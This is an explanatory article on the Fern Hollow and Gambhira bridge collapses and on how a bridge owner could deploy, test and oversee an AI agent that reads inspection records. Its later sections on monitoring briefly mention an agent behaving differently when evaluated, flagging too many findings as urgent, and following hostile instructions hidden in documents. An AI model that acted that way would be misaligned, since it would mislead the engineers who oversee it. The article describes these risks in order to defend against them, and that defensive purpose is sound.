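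| 2011 | Superstructure rating falls from 5 to 4, which should have triggered yearly inspections | No inspection in 2012 |
| 2013 | A hole of 11 by 11 inches; urgent request for a stability analysis | New load rating and a 26-ton limit in 2014 |
| 2019 | All four legs in the worst condition state, which calls for a structural review | Investigators found no review |
| 2021 | A hole of 12 by 12 inches | Collapse four months later |

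Pennsylvania gives each recommended repair a priority code. Code 0 means action within seven days, code 1 within six months, and code 2 by the next routine inspection, which was 24 months for this bridge. The leg repairs always got code 2. The state's tracking reports covered only codes 0 and 1, so nobody at the state followed the leg repairs. Damaged weight-limit signs did get a high priority. When the city was slow to fix them, the bridge had two extra inspections in 2018, and the city eventually corrected the signs.

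Even code 0, the highest priority, did not guarantee a quick repair. Inspectors gave that code to a rusted-through cross-brace in September 2018, but it was still there in December, when a resident posted a photograph of it on Twitter. The resident says the brace was gone within a couple of weeks.

The legs probably got the wrong code because the engineer who signed the inspection plan had not listed them as fracture-critical. The engineer thought they were only in compression, but parts of them were in tension and had no backup, which made them fracture-critical. Since 2009, state guidance had listed rust holes in fracture-critical members as an example of code 0. The NTSB concluded that listing the legs correctly would probably have led to action within seven days. Investigators found the same omission on one of ten similar bridges they checked in Pennsylvania.

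### Three errors in one load rating

The 2014 load rating should have led to the bridge's closure. The NTSB found three errors in it, all of which made the bridge look stronger than it was.

The engineers assumed the asphalt was three inches thick, but it was nearly twice that, so the bridge weighed about 17% more than they had calculated.

They also treated the legs as firmly held at both ends, although the cross-braces had failed and the cables that replaced them gave too little support. For a slender column, the load that causes buckling is:

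buckling load = π² × bending stiffness ÷ (K × length)²

K depends on how firmly the ends are held. If K doubles, the column can carry only a quarter as much.

Finally, they averaged the missing steel over the whole length of each leg. If a 40-foot leg has lost 80% of its steel along one foot of its length, the average loss is only 2%, but the leg will fail at that section.

With all three errors corrected, the weight limit is less than 3 tons, a level at which the rules required closure. After the collapse, FHWA judged that the superstructure should have been rated 3 (serious) or even 2 (critical) instead of 4.

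The NTSB doubted that more accurate rust measurements would have changed the city's response, because the city was already leaving the recommended repairs undone. The measurements could still have affected the load rating calculation.

### What an agent could have done with the records

An agent could have noticed the repeated recommendation, even though three engineering firms inspected the bridge between 2005 and 2021 and their wording varied. A language model is good at recognizing that "reinforce the stiffeners" and "repair/replace stiffeners" refer to the same job. Ordinary code could then have reported in September 2009 that the first 24-month deadline had passed.

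An agent could also have noticed that inspectors wrote about the "fracture-critical frame legs" in 2014, but the plan for the same bridge did not list the legs as fracture-critical. Asking an engineer to resolve this contradiction might have been the most useful thing the agent could do, because the answer would have changed the repair deadline from 24 months to seven days.

Simple rules would have caught the missing 2012 inspection and the missing structural review. The missing repair records are harder to interpret, because Pittsburgh's records were so poor that a missing invoice was weak evidence that the work hadn't been done. The agent should have asked for a photograph of the legs instead of reporting that nobody had painted them.

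An agent could have only partly recalculated the load rating. It could have noticed that the assumed support for the legs was inconsistent with the failed braces, and tried other values of K. But the 2013 inspection report also gave the asphalt as three inches thick, so the agent would probably have repeated that error. The agent could not have calculated the strength of the weakest spot, because inspectors had not measured the remaining steel. But it could have reported that the 26-ton limit depended on that steel, and asked for someone to clean off the rust and measure it.

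The agent could then have sent the case to the state. Pennsylvania could not force the city to repair the bridge, but it could lower the weight limit or close the bridge.

This account benefits from hindsight, because an agent in 2015 would have been reading the records of every bridge in the city. A fair test would replay the old records of several dozen bridges and count how many cases the agent ranked above this one.

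Some of this work doesn't need a language model, but closing a bridge takes someone with the authority to do it. In 2017, FHWA ran a simple search of the federal inventory and found 120 Mississippi bridges that were rated 2 and still open. Four of the first six it reviewed needed to be closed or repaired. The effort eventually led the governor to declare an emergency, and 378 bridges were closed.

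### The Gambhira bridge

A bridge near Gambhira in Gujarat, India, collapsed during the morning rush on 9 July 2025, killing 22 people. It had opened in 1985 and carried about 100,000 vehicles a day, according to The Indian Express's *Year after Vadodara bridge collapse killed 22* (2026).

According to the official preliminary finding, reported by ThePrint, the bridge collapsed because of the crushing of the "pedestal and articulation joints". A pedestal is a concrete element that passes load to the foundation, according to Scroll's *Vadodara bridge collapsed due to ‘crushing of pedestal, articulation joints’*. The state government suspended four officials for negligence. It told the state assembly that it had inspected the bridge on 15 May, less than two months before the collapse, according to Outlook India's *Gambhira Bridge Was Inspected In May, Gujarat Govt Tells Assembly*.

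How much officials knew beforehand is disputed. An activist, Lakhan Darbar, says he warned the roads department in August 2022. The Week's *Activist had flagged 'dangerous' condition of bridge 3 yrs ago* (2025) quotes a recording of that conversation, which circulated after the collapse. In it, an official agrees that the bridge may not last long, mentions a consultant's survey and a proposal sent to superiors, and asks, "But how can we just shut the bridge?" A department engineer said the department's inspection had found no major damage and nobody had demanded a closure. The government said it received no warnings in the six months before the collapse, but that period does not include August 2022.

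The remedy depends on which account is correct. If the recording is genuine, the department suspected the danger but did not act on it, as in Pittsburgh. If the engineer is right, the inspectors missed a fatal weakness, and better detection might have saved the bridge.

### Money and the decision to close

An agent could have drafted the proposal for a new bridge at Gambhira and estimated its cost, but it could not have approved the funding. After the collapse, the state approved a replacement within two weeks and finished it in 12 months. The state also re-inspected 6,529 bridges, closed 18 and barred heavy vehicles from 148.

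After the collapse, Pittsburgh also spent more on its bridges. It spent $1.27 million on inspection, maintenance and repair in the year from August 2022, more than in the four years from 2018 to 2021 combined. A city official told reporters that Pittsburgh did not dispute NTSB's findings and had since created a bridge asset management program, according to Pittsburgh Union Progress' *NTSB cites Pittsburgh state federal failures in Fern Hollow collapse* (2024).

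Lack of money was only part of the problem. The city had a bridge maintenance contract from 2019 and used it on other bridges, but had no record of using it on Fern Hollow. An agent can make such a choice harder to overlook by showing the council each overdue repair, its cost and which official can close the bridge, though the council can still refuse the repair.

### Following a finding until the repair is done

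NTSB issued 11 new recommendations. It asked Pennsylvania to publish yearly figures on completed repairs and to evaluate Pittsburgh's reforms, and asked the city to record how much asphalt it removes and lays. FHWA was to have owners of similar bridges check their lists of fracture-critical members, and to review load ratings on badly deteriorated bridges. An owner can apply the same lessons to each serious finding with a procedure like this:

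1. **One number for each defect.** The number stays the same from one inspection to the next, so repeating a recommendation does not restart the clock.
2. **A named owner.** One person, with a named deputy, is responsible for the repair. A department's shared inbox is not enough.
3. **A deadline and a temporary measure.** An engineer sets both according to what would happen if the part failed. The temporary measure might be a prop, a lower weight limit or a closed lane.
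4. **Automatic escalation.** A missed deadline goes to someone with more authority, and finally to whoever can close the bridge. Only an engineer can extend it, with a written reason.
5. **Proof of repair.** Someone other than the contractor visits, takes dated photographs and measures the result. For a drain, that person should pour water in and see where it comes out.

At Fern Hollow, the leg repairs would have become overdue in September 2009. If the city missed a second deadline, the procedure could require it to restrict traffic unless an engineer certified in writing that the bridge was safe, so the bridge would no longer stay open by default.

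An agent can match new findings to old ones, draft reminders and check that the photographs show the right part. Ordinary code should track and enforce deadlines, so that a language model cannot miss one or extend it without good reason.

### When minor warnings bury a serious one

An agent that reads every report will find far more defects than an owner can fix. If it raises 400 warnings a month and staff can deal with 40, then 4,320 will be waiting after a year. If staff take them in the order they arrived, a new warning about a cracked main girder will wait nine years.

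Sorting by priority helps only if the priorities are right. Pennsylvania's system ranked warnings about signs above warnings about the holes in the bridge's legs. An agent can also make priority codes useless by marking too many findings as urgent, perhaps because its developers penalized it only when it missed a defect.

The owner can reduce the backlog by merging repeated warnings about one defect and sending routine jobs, such as cleaning drains, straight to a maintenance schedule. Findings on members whose failure could bring down a bridge need a separate, short list that an engineer reads in full. A minor job should get higher priority if nobody does it or the damage grows. The Fern Hollow bridge collapsed because of corrosion caused by clogged drains, which were a routine item.

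When testers plant defects in ordinary data, they should also record how long the warning about each one takes to reach someone who can act. An agent that detects every planted defect but lists one 300th has, for practical purposes, failed the test.

### Whether an agent should close a bridge

Automatic closures already exist for sudden dangers. In 2001, barges knocked down part of the Queen Isabella Causeway in Texas, and eight people died. The state later installed a system that detects a break in the bridge and signals drivers to stop. Some flood-prone roads have water sensors that turn on warning lights or lower gates. On mountain railways, falling rocks can break a wire, which sets the signals to stop until staff have checked the track. For high winds, bridge operators usually follow fixed limits, and a person often orders the closure.

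Most of these systems measure the danger directly and follow one simple rule, which engineers can test thoroughly. Putting a language model between the sensor and the barrier would add delay and a new source of error.

People can also act quickly if the message reaches them. In Baltimore in 2024, police stopped traffic onto the Francis Scott Key Bridge in the short time between a ship's warning and its collision with the bridge. But six members of a road crew on the bridge died. An automatic siren might have given them a better chance of surviving.

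Corrosion rarely requires a decision within seconds. At Fern Hollow, an agent that found the contradictions in the records would have had years to call an engineer, so it would not have needed to operate a barrier itself. An agent that finds such contradictions should alert the engineer on duty, who already has the authority to close a lane, and keep calling until someone answers.

Closing a bridge on a false alarm can do harm. The Gambhira collapse forced a detour of about 45 km, which would add 45 minutes to an ambulance trip at 60 km/h. Closing a bridge with the same traffic and detour for two hours would affect about 8,300 vehicles and add as much as 375,000 km of driving. The diverted trucks might also cross a weaker bridge. With hourly checks and a 1% false alarm rate, an owner who closed the bridge at every alarm would close it unnecessarily about 88 times a year, and would soon switch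 the system off.

There is still a good case for letting machines restrict traffic in a few situations engineers have defined in advance. For example, fixed code could close a bridge when two different kinds of sensor show that a span has dropped, or bar trucks when a serious alarm has gone unanswered for 15 minutes. The agent could request a closure, but it should not be able to change these rules.

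Reopening a bridge should require a person's approval, because drivers complain about an unnecessary closure within minutes, but an unsafe reopening may go unnoticed until the bridge fails. A normal sensor reading is also weak evidence of safety after a flood or a ship strike. Floodwater, for example, may have washed soil from the foundations before it receded. Wind is a partial exception because the danger to high-sided vehicles usually passes with the gusts, but an operator can quickly confirm that it has passed.

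This rule could keep a sound bridge closed for too long if nobody is available to inspect it. Before turning on automatic closure, the owner should guarantee that an engineer can arrive within a set time, such as two hours, and agree on what the engineer must check.

A bridge can also reopen to only some traffic. In April 2026, after a safety audit, officials in Gujarat reopened the repaired Gambhira bridge to two-wheelers only, with physical measures planned to keep other vehicles off (The Indian Express, *9 months after collapse that killed 22, restored Gambhira bridge opens*, 2026). Elsewhere in the state, inspectors noticed that a foundation of a six-year-old bridge over the Karjan River had settled. Officials ordered a full assessment and then stopped traffic (The Indian Express, *FIR against Surat firm after 6-year-old bridge found unsafe in Narmada district*).

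## Putting an agent into service and keeping watch on it

An owner can introduce an agent gradually, just as officials in Gujarat reopened the repaired Gambhira bridge to the lightest traffic first. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), cybersecurity agencies from five countries, led by Australia's (ASD's ACSC), recommend giving an agent more access and independence in phases and withdrawing both after failures. For bridge maintenance, an owner could use four stages, with example limits shown in the table.

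| Stage | What the agent does | Test before entry | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Works on records from past years | The verifier rejects planted wrong bridge numbers | The agent misses a third serious case out of 61 |
| Shadow mode | Works on current data while its outputs affect no decision | The agent passes the replay and can only read records | It makes more recommendations than staff could review |
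| Advice | Gives recommendations to engineers | Reviewers have enough hours, and catch enough planted errors | Checkers find six errors in a monthly sample of 100, or one that could leave a dangerous bridge open |
| Limited actions | Takes a few reversible steps, such as booking an extra inspection | Engineers have approved many requests of the same kind, and staff have practised cancelling them | Engineers cancel three of ten bookings |

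To pass the replay, an agent can miss at most two of the 61 serious cases. One that finds only 90% of such cases has a 4.9% chance of passing, so a pass is evidence of a detection rate of at least 90%. The test also rejects many good agents. One that finds 95% of serious cases would fail about 59% of the time, and one that finds 98% about 12%. If the supplier corrects the agent after a failure, the owner needs new cases to retest it.

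Shadow mode shows how well the agent handles today's forms and cameras, but it is a slow way to measure how often the agent misses rare damage. An owner with five critical findings a year would need almost six years to collect 29. Workload is much quicker to measure. If the agent makes 700 recommendations a month and reviewers can carefully check only 400, the agent needs a narrower task before it starts advising anyone.

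Someone should still read the most serious warnings during shadow mode. If the agent reports a crack in a nonredundant member, an engineer must look at it, even though this spoils the comparison for that bridge.

The limit for the advice stage assumes that careful checks normally find two errors per 100 recommendations. At that rate, a monthly sample of 100 would contain six or more errors, enough to trigger a pause, by chance in about one month in 65. The sample would trigger a pause 94% of the time if the error rate rose to 10%, but only 38% of the time if it rose to 5%, so a smaller increase in errors could go undetected for several months.

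Suppose the agent can take limited actions, such as booking visits, and engineers normally cancel 5% of its bookings. They would cancel three or more out of ten by chance only about 1% of the time. The owner should also cap spending. If a visit costs $5,000, a cap of ten visits a month limits waste to $50,000 a month, even if every booking is wrong.

The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out much of what suppliers now sell to bridge owners, including condition ratings. The advice is most convincing for agents that can take actions, because a read-only agent can do less damage as long as inspectors keep looking for defects it has not reported.

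### The Utsunomiya trial

Shinohara, who tested a verifier in the simulated SynthTown, also ran a prototype in shadow mode on public records for 1,733 bridges in Utsunomiya, Japan. The prototype matched records from different sources by bridge name, route and location, then scored the bridges on factors such as structural weakness, importance to traffic and time since the last inspection.

For 22 of the bridges, the software also used satellite radar measurements of movement at 1,592 points. Buildings and viewing angles prevent the radar from measuring some surfaces. Where the view was poor, the software did not treat a lack of recorded movement as evidence of safety, and it kept or increased the need for a check from the ground.

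The software produced 500 priority cards, each with the available evidence and a proposed type of action. It then selected 108 inspections or patrols to fit a yearly limit on staff capacity. A separate planner scheduled 900 actions over 30 years. The average is exactly 30 a year, so the planner's limit on the number of projects may have determined the total more than the bridges' condition did.

The trial showed that the software can process a whole city's records, but not that it chose the right bridges. No expert had yet compared the cards with the city's own plans, and Shinohara reports no evidence that the schedule would reduce failures, costs or disruption. The city had not adopted the system. The tests with planted agent faults took place only in SynthTown, so the trial also provides little evidence of how a language model would behave on real records.

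Many of the cards were probably based on little evidence. The project's shared catalogue had 106 linked inspection reports, so if each report covers one bridge, at least 394 of the 500 cards had no report to support them.

Shinohara proposes that infrastructure managers next review a sample of cards from each category, compare them with existing inspection and repair plans, and record missing or misleading evidence. The managers would also measure how long it takes to reconstruct each recommendation. Sampling by category matters because 391 of the 500 cards were in category E and only 15 in category A, so a simple random sample of 50 would include one or two from category A.

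The proposed measures are:

- the share of evidence links that lead to the right record
- the number of plans that break a budget or other limit
- experts' ratings of the explanations
- whether the system abstains when evidence is missing
- how much the selected work changes when the budget or the reliability of the observations changes

Only after this review would Shinohara connect the agent to systems that approve work or issue orders.

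These measures are sensible, but most of them concern the cards the software produced. The other 1,233 bridges had no card, and missing a dangerous bridge among them would be the worst error. Inspectors should visit a random sample of those bridges. If they visit 100 and find nothing urgent, the share of the 1,233 with urgent problems is probably below 3%, which could still mean up to 37 bridges.

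Engineers should also write their own priority list before they see the cards, and a simple formula should rank the same bridges for comparison. Crews then need to record what they find at each of the 108 places. Without those results, the trial can measure whether experts like the recommendations but not whether the visits were worthwhile.

### What changes after launch

An agent can get worse even if no one at the agency changes it, so earlier test results may stop being accurate. The table lists four common causes of decline and the tests to repeat.

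| Change | What can go wrong | What to rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier replaces the language model or edits its instructions | The agent fails on cases it used to handle | The full replay, questions about missing records, and a short period in shadow mode |
| Sensors age, or staff replace them | Drift looks like damage or hides it | A comparison with a reference instrument, then the alarm test with simulated damage |
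| Inspection reports change format | The agent reads the wrong field or skips one | A comparison of extracted entries with the originals, including every rating of 4 or below |
| Crews repair or alter the bridge | Old drawings, load ratings and normal sensor readings no longer apply | An engineer's check of the drawings and load rating, then the alarm test with a new baseline |

A new model can be more accurate overall than the one it replaces and still get cases wrong that the old one got right. Suppose the old model gets 20 of 500 test cases wrong and the new one gets 15 wrong, with three errors in common. The new model has fixed 17 errors but introduced 12. Engineers should review those 12 before the switch, because staff may have learned to watch for the old model's mistakes and will not expect the new ones.

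ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend keeping earlier versions so that an owner can return to one that worked. This may be impossible if the model runs on a supplier's computers and the supplier has retired the earlier version. The contract should therefore require advance notice of changes and continued access to the old version while the owner retests. An owner that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can keep the same version for as long as it likes, but must maintain the system.

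As with the Connecticut ranking, repairs can make a good forecast look bad. An early version of SynthTown's evaluation compared repaired components with forecasts that assumed no repair, and the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual results was about 0.25. When the forecasts took the repairs into account, the gap was about 0.04. An owner who retrained the agent because of the first result would be responding to an error in the evaluation rather than in the agent.

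ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, so scheduled tests are not enough. The planted errors and random checks used in normal service should look like ordinary work.

### Records that still make sense years later

At Memphis, an ultrasonic test from 1982 influenced a decision almost 30 years later. A decision based on an agent's advice may matter for just as long. By then the agent's supplier may no longer exist, and running the model again might not reproduce the original answer.

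The owner therefore needs to save what happened at the time:

- the request, and the person or alarm that triggered it
- the versions of the model, its instructions and every tool
- each tool call with its inputs and results, including failed calls
- copies of the passages, photographs and original sensor readings that the agent used
- the agent's answer and the verifier's result
- what the engineer saw, changed and decided, with the reason and the time
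- what crews then did on the bridge

Keeping a copy of the inspection report is better than keeping a link to it, because staff may later correct or replace the report. The model's account of its reasoning is also worth keeping, but an investigator should check it against the tool calls.

The agent should have no permission to change or delete these records. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise holding any deletion request until a person has reviewed it. Shinohara's prototype uses a store that the software can only add to, so a correction does not erase the original entry.

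An owner can test the records once a year by choosing five old decisions at random and asking someone who was not involved to explain each one from the records. If that person cannot tell which report the agent used or who approved the work, the records need more detail. Records of decisions about critical members should probably be kept as long as the bridge stands.

### Keeping the agent away from the controls

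Security guidance for infrastructure distinguishes office computers from operational technology, the computers that monitor or control physical equipment such as dam gates, tunnel fans and the barriers on a movable bridge. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from six other countries conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. The guidance is voluntary, but an owner who ignores it should have a good reason.

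The agencies prefer that the control network send data out and that the AI system have no standing connection back in. For example, a dam's control system could send water levels to a separate database every minute. The agent reads the database and tells an operator if a level is unusual. If someone takes over the agent, it still has no connection to the gates.

Documents that an agent reads can carry hostile instructions, so its permissions have to limit the harm it could do if it followed them. An agent that drafts inspection reports needs to read copies of the records and write to a drafts folder, but doesn't need access to the inventory's weight limits or the work-order system. ASD's ACSC and its partners also want each agent to be unable to change its own permissions and to have its own identity, so that staff can tell its actions from a person's.

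On 30 November 2026, CISA warned that attackers were using AI agents against government bodies and critical infrastructure organisations, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. The attackers' techniques were familiar, but AI let them work faster and reach more targets. CISA's advice included dividing networks into separate parts and keeping logs on a separate, tamper-protected system.

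Owners also need to be able to work without the agent. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational* describes a CISA programme that asks operators to prepare to work for weeks or months while disconnected from outside networks. An agent that depends on a supplier's cloud service would be unavailable throughout that time.

Returning to manual work takes more people than many plans assume. Suppose an agent prepares 1,000 cases a month and engineers spend 120 hours reviewing them. If each case takes 25 minutes by hand, they could complete only 288 in the same time. The owner should decide in advance which cases come first, such as sensor alarms and overdue repairs on critical members. Staff should then practice working with the agent switched off, including finding the original records.

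More specific guidance may follow. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) outlines a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* reports that a September 2026 executive order directs agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so searches for new federal documents should include both terms.

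### Reporting incidents and near misses

Suppose an agent reads an outdated report and recommends raising a bridge's weight limit, and an engineer catches the mistake before the limit changes. The agent may still be making the same mistake for another owner, so the engineer should pause that type of recommendation, save the log and search for similar cases. If an earlier error has already put people at risk, the engineer should first tell whoever can restrict traffic.

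Structural engineers can already share such cases through Collaborative Reporting for Safer Structures (CROSS), established in Britain in 2005. CROSS accepts confidential reports of failures, safety concerns and near misses, removes identifying details, asks experts to comment and publishes the lessons. Its methods come from a system that NASA developed for aviation. Bell's *Confidential Reporting on Structural Safety* describes an American counterpart, CROSS-US.

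CROSS has published more than 1,000 safety reports over 20 years, according to the Institution of Structural Engineers' *What we're learning from CROSS*. Poor checking and underinvestment in maintenance are among the recurring causes.

The scheme already covers software problems. In October 2025, CROSS (2025) published a concern that outdated design software might be giving unsafe results. *CROSS Safety Reporting Examples* (Livesey) describes a brick retaining wall whose computer model assumed firm support on three sides, although the design had movement joints every 4.5 metres. An agent that builds structural models could easily make that kind of mistake.

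A useful report of an agent's error would describe the task, the type of records involved, the wrong output, how someone caught it and which checks missed it. It should also state how many similar recommendations the agent had made, because three errors in 100 call for a different response from three in 100,000.

CROSS keeps product names secret, which protects the people who report but prevents other owners from learning that they use the same faulty version. Suppliers therefore need a separate duty to warn their customers. CISA and its partners recommend that suppliers disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, and an owner can make this a contract requirement with a deadline.

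It is unclear whether a language-model agent has already contributed to an incident on a bridge, tunnel or dam. The two CROSS cases above involve conventional software. Having few publicly reported incidents would be weak evidence of safety, since near misses seldom become public unless someone chooses to report them, and investigators may not think to ask whether an agent drafted the inspection report. Accident investigators and bridge owners should add that question to their standard forms now, while few agents are in service.
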